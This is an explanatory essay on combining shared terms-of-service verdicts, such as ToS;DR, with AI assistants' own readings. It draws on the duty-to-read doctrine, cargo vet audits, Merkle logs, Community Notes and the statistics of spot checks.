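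One of Google's AI tools criticised Google's own terms in a conversation with the MediaPost columnist, but a single conversation cannot rule out bias. An auditor could give an assistant the same contract many times under different company names, including the name of the assistant's maker, and compare the warnings. ToS;DR's grades are easier to check for bias because the points and formula behind them are public.

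### Should AI reading weaken protection against unread terms?

American courts generally hold people to the written terms of their contracts, whether or not they read them, under a doctrine called the duty to read. In *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, Benoliel and Becher (2019) tested the terms of 500 popular American websites and found them about as hard to read as academic journal articles. A summary of the article by the consumer group Public Citizen calls the doctrine one-sided because courts routinely apply it to consumers while asking much less of the companies that write the terms.

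Courts can soften the rule by striking out shockingly unfair terms, partly because they know nobody reads them. AI weakens that justification. If an assistant can read Larkfile's terms for about 4 cents, a judge might reasonably ask why the parent did not use one. Arbel and Becher warned in 2022 that smart readers might lead judges and policymakers to become less vigilant too soon. Arbel urges policymakers not to expand the duty to read prematurely.

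That caution is reasonable because assistants have done poorly on some questions about data sharing, and a company can write its terms to mislead them. Many people will not use an assistant for every contract, and those who do still cannot remove the training clause.

EU law is less vulnerable to this argument. The 1993 directive protects consumers from terms they did not negotiate, and an AI system that reads a contract has not negotiated it. In *Costea* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that even a lawyer with relevant expertise can count as a consumer when borrowing for private purposes. An assistant's knowledge should therefore not remove the parent's protection either. But the directive also requires companies to write terms in plain language, and courts judge this by what an average consumer would understand. They could accept less plain terms if they came to assume that the average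 consumer has an AI assistant.

A stricter duty to read would also leave consumers with most of the losses from AI errors. If the parent's assistant missed the arbitration clause, the parent would still be bound by it and would probably have no useful claim against the assistant's maker. Courts should not expect people to rely on AI readers unless someone else pays for their mistakes.

A narrower rule would enforce the clause only against people who had received a correct warning. Larkfile might be able to prove from the parent's chat history that the parent had received one. But this rule would discourage people from checking, because a parent who asked an assistant could lose a defence that a neighbour who never looked at the terms would keep.

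## Combining shared verdicts with personal review

Everyone who opens Larkfile's terms needs to know that the training clause covers every photo, so a combined design publishes one checked reading of the clause. It leaves the advice to each person's own assistant, since only the photographer needs to know that the clause conflicts with a promise to a client.

### One review of Larkfile's terms

Suppose the photographer is about to sign up. A combined review could take five steps:

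1. **Identify the text.** The assistant takes the terms from the photographer's browser and calculates their hash.
2. **Look for a verdict on that version.** If the database only has a verdict on an older version, the assistant compares the two texts and reads the changed lines itself.
3. **Check the quotations.** The assistant confirms that each quoted clause is in the terms and supports the finding attached to it.
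4. **Apply the photographer's circumstances.** It combines the findings with facts the database doesn't have, such as the promise that nobody will train AI on a couple's wedding pictures. It advises the photographer not to upload them.
5. **Report any disagreement.** Suppose the verdict states that users cannot opt out of training, but the assistant finds an opt-out in section 12. It shows the photographer both passages. It then sends the database the hash, the disputed finding and the sentence from section 12, but nothing about the photographer's clients.

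The database marks the finding as disputed until a curator decides who is right. In the meantime, the assistant should tell the photographer about the disagreement rather than silently choose a side.

### Choosing whose audits to trust

Programmers already divide work this way. Software written in Rust usually includes packages of other people's code, called crates. A malicious crate can compromise every program that uses it, so careful teams audit crates before using them. Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) explains that the company's projects often used the same crates and could end up auditing them several times.

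Mozilla and several partners built cargo vet, a tool for sharing this work. In *Securing our Rust supply chain with cargo-vet*, Holley (2022) announced that Firefox, which then used almost 400 outside crates, would reject new ones that nobody had audited. Each audit record lists the auditor, the crate, the version and the criterion it met. Code that goes to users normally has to meet the "safe to deploy" criterion, but "safe to run" is enough for a testing tool.

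Each project also chooses whose audits to import. Mozilla's published settings for Firefox list five sources, including Google and the Bytecode Alliance, a software nonprofit. Cargo vet reports any missing audits. A sample message from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome, lists two crates with their versions and the criteria each still has to meet, and includes an estimate that 849 lines of code need reading.

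The photographer's assistant could follow similar rules. It might accept findings about wording from ToS;DR, accept findings about legal effect only from an Irish consumer organisation, and ignore everyone else. The developers of Fuchsia, a Google operating system, also separate facts from judgment. They use the same standard to grade every crate's risk of one type of bug from 0 to 4, but the risk they accept varies by crate.

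Cargo vet also reduces the work of reviewing updates. The documentation for Aranya, another software project, describes a "relative audit", which covers only the changes between two versions. A contract reviewer could likewise check only the changes when Larkfile updates its terms.

The tool lets an auditor approve everything a trusted account publishes between two dates. Mozilla has one such approval that runs from 2019 to 2026. This makes sense when the auditor knows the authors, but it would be dangerous for contracts. If a reviewer approved Larkfile's future terms in advance, Larkfile could add any clause and it would already be approved.

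The end dates at least force someone to renew the approval. In August 2025, kasferdowsi (2025), in *[cargo vet] Update expired audits*, reported that many of the Bytecode Alliance's approvals had expired three weeks earlier. A maintainer replied within minutes that a fix was under way because the group's own automatic checks had started to fail. An expired contract verdict should likewise visibly stop working instead of continuing to show an old grade.

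The evidence on cargo vet shows how much code people have audited, but not how many attacks those audits have stopped. When cargo vet launched, Firefox exempted most of the crates it already used, and a later copy of the settings still lists more than 100 exemptions. Holley acknowledged that nobody can independently verify that an auditor did the work properly, so Mozilla appointed people to decide which audits to accept. Contract verdicts are easier to check because anyone can compare a quotation with its clause.

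A shared system also needs enough people to do the auditing. In *llm reviews in cargo crev*, the developer dpc describes losing enthusiasm for a rival tool around 2020 because programmers had no time to review code. The tool now accepts and labels reviews written with AI, and is adding ways for users to ignore them.

*Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a program could weigh such evidence for each user. Users assign a number to each assumption they might make about a crate, with higher numbers for assumptions they are less willing to make. The program then finds the set of assumptions with the lowest total that would justify calling the crate safe. In one example, a user could assume that a crate has many downloads (30) and that popular crates are safe (20), for a total of 50. Trusting the two authors involved (20 and 5) and accepting two rules that link their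 reputations to safety (10 each) totals 45, so the program reports that argument. The photographer could give a low number to trusting a curator's approval and a high one to trusting an unchecked AI finding.

The researchers tested it on imitations of the 100 most downloaded crates, with altered names and authors. It rated most of them critical but 25 safe. Those 25 ratings were not entirely wrong, since the imitations contained the original, harmless code, but they show that a personal score can still miss a suspicious source.

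### Making changes to a verdict visible

An assistant that relies on a stored verdict needs a way to detect whether someone has secretly changed it. An append-only public log lets people add entries but not alter or delete old ones without detection. To correct a verdict, a curator adds a new entry that replaces the old one, and both stay visible.

The usual method is a Merkle tree. Software hashes every entry, then repeatedly pairs the hashes and hashes each pair until a single hash remains. Changing any old entry changes that final hash. If the photographer's assistant saved the final hash last week, it can ask for proof that today's log still contains everything from last week's. The proofs are short. Showing that one verdict is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

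Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind through Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2015, a company owned by Symantec issued a certificate for google.com without permission. The logs did not prevent the mistake, but Google found the certificate in them.

A verdict log would have the same limit. If an intruder used a curator's stolen password to approve a false point, the log would preserve that point. The operator could also show different logs to different people, so outsiders would need to compare the final hashes they receive. The log would have to include ToS;DR's cases and grading rule, because changing either can change a grade without changing any points. It should leave out contributors' personal details, which would be hard to remove later.

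### Agreement between people who usually disagree

X's Community Notes offers a different way to decide which verdicts to publish. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the model behind the decision:

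predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all these values from past ratings. If only people with one viewpoint like a note, the last term explains their ratings and the helpfulness score stays low. If people with opposing viewpoints like it, the viewpoint terms tend to cancel out, so the helpfulness score must be high to explain the ratings. The basic rule is to show a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

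For contracts, the two sides might be consumer advocates and company lawyers. If both accept a statement about Larkfile's training clause, the statement is probably fair. But their agreement can't settle a legal question, since both sides could be wrong about how an Irish court would rule.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and AI systems write notes but only people rate them. X adopted this division in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026 but used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

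Outside studies also found that the AI notes did better than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, centre and right all rated the AI notes higher on average, with the smallest gap on the right. These ratings measure helpfulness rather than accuracy.

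Notes seem to reduce sharing of the posts they appear on. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62%. But Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published only 8.3% of notes between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. More recently, R Street Institute measured a median delay of about six hours for notes that got a decision.

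ToS;DR could not copy this system with its present volunteers. A note effectively needs at least 10 ratings before X will show it. At two minutes per rating, collecting 10 ratings for each of the 5,000 points in ToS;DR's backlog would take almost 1,700 hours.

A small group of raters would also be easy to manipulate. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the system stopped publishing any helpful notes once about 12% of raters consistently marked them down, even without coordinating. The simulations had 10,750 raters, so the threshold may differ elsewhere, but in a project with 25 raters, 12% is three people, and Larkfile could easily supply them.

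### A working hybrid

A small tool, *privacy-policy-reviewer* by the developer amanahuja, already combines ToS;DR's data with a language model. It is a set of instructions for an AI assistant, which looks up the service on ToS;DR and asks the user to confirm the match. The assistant also asks where the user lives and how sensitive the situation is. The strictest setting is meant for matters such as health or immigration.

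The assistant then fills in a scorecard with 12 rows, including data sharing and arbitration. It uses ToS;DR's approved points unchanged where they exist. Elsewhere, it reads the policy and supports each finding with a quotation. Labels show whether each finding came from ToS;DR or the model.

The instructions contain no rule for a conflict between a ToS;DR verdict and the assistant's own reading of a policy. The assistant would usually miss such a conflict, because it is instructed not to fetch the policy for any row that ToS;DR covers. If Larkfile had added an opt-out since the last review, the assistant would repeat the old warning and label it "TOSDR-verified". It also doesn't compare versions of the policy. If ToS;DR covers only part of a row, the assistant labels each finding separately, so a contradiction could appear there. The user would have to notice and resolve it.

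This order saves work but loses most of the benefit of having two readers. Hashing the text and checking ToS;DR's quotations against it would fix part of the problem with little extra work.

### Spot checks by users' assistants

Checking quotations won't reveal a clause that the shared verdict missed. For that, some assistants have to read the whole document before they see the verdict, then compare. Not everyone needs to do this. If each independent re-reading has a probability *d* of catching an error, the chance that *n* re-readings all miss it is

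(1 − *d*)ⁿ

With *d* = 30% and *n* = 20, that is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. Twenty readings by Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about 84 cents. If a million people look up Larkfile each year and one assistant in a thousand does a full re-reading, the database would collect 20 re-readings in about a week. For the photo lab with 400 customers, collecting 20 would take 18 days even if every customer's assistant did one.

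This result depends heavily on the readings being independent. Suppose assistants catch half of all errors 60% of the time and never catch the other half. The average catch rate is still 30%, but 20 re-readings would miss about 50% of errors, compared with 0.08% if the readings were independent. The correlation between readers here is 0.43, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine models. If all 20 readings came from one assistant that always gave the same answer, they would miss 70%. A database should therefore spread its checks across different models, and could plant known errors in test verdicts to measure how many the assistants catch.

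Re-readings also produce false alarms. Suppose each re-reading has a 5% chance of disputing a correct finding. The table shows what happens if curators investigate only when a minimum number of the 20 independent re-readings raise the same objection.

| Objections needed | Errors that reach a curator | Correct findings that reach a curator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 64% |
| 2 | 99% | 26% |
| 3 | 96% | 8% |
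| 4 | 89% | 2% |

Requiring three objections would spare curators most of the false alarms and still catch nearly all the errors. This would also work less well if the assistants' judgments were correlated, because several could make the same mistaken objection.

### Deference, false reports and privacy

Spot checks work only if some people keep checking, but users and their assistants may accept a verdict labeled "approved" without checking it. *Trusting code in the wild* (2024) found that only 24% of the Rust developers it surveyed reviewed the outside code they used. On X in June 2026, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had only AI-written ones. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI notes, but some people may have stopped writing notes because one was already there. However, R Street Institute found that the number of human notes stayed fairly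 steady while AI notes increased.

A few people or AI systems can also end up writing most of the shared verdicts. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* warns that power over the notes is passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. If one AI system wrote most shared verdicts and users checked them with the same system, their review would not add an independent reading.

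Larkfile could also send thousands of false disagreement reports to keep an accurate warning marked as disputed. X limits a similar problem by basing AI writers' quotas on the quality of their notes. A new writer must pass automatic quality checks on 50 notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its score, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

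A contract database could set each reporter's quota of reports based on how often curators uphold their objections. Most individuals would send too few reports to build a record, so the quota would have to apply to the company that makes their AI assistant. A patient attacker could still build a good record by reporting on easy clauses, so a report should never change a verdict unless a curator approves the change.

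Finally, a lookup can reveal which services a person is considering. The existing hybrid, for example, sends the service's name to ToS;DR. Downloading every verdict in advance, as ToS;DR's extension does with its grades, avoids this, but the copy may be out of date.

A compromise is to send only the first part of the document's hash. Suppose the database covers 100,000 documents and the assistant sends two characters, each with 16 possible values. The database returns the verdicts for all documents whose hashes begin with those characters, about 390, and the assistant picks out the right one on the user's computer. The operator might still guess that the user was looking up Larkfile if the other 389 documents were obscure. A disagreement report removes this protection because it has to identify the document, so the assistant should ask the user before sending one.
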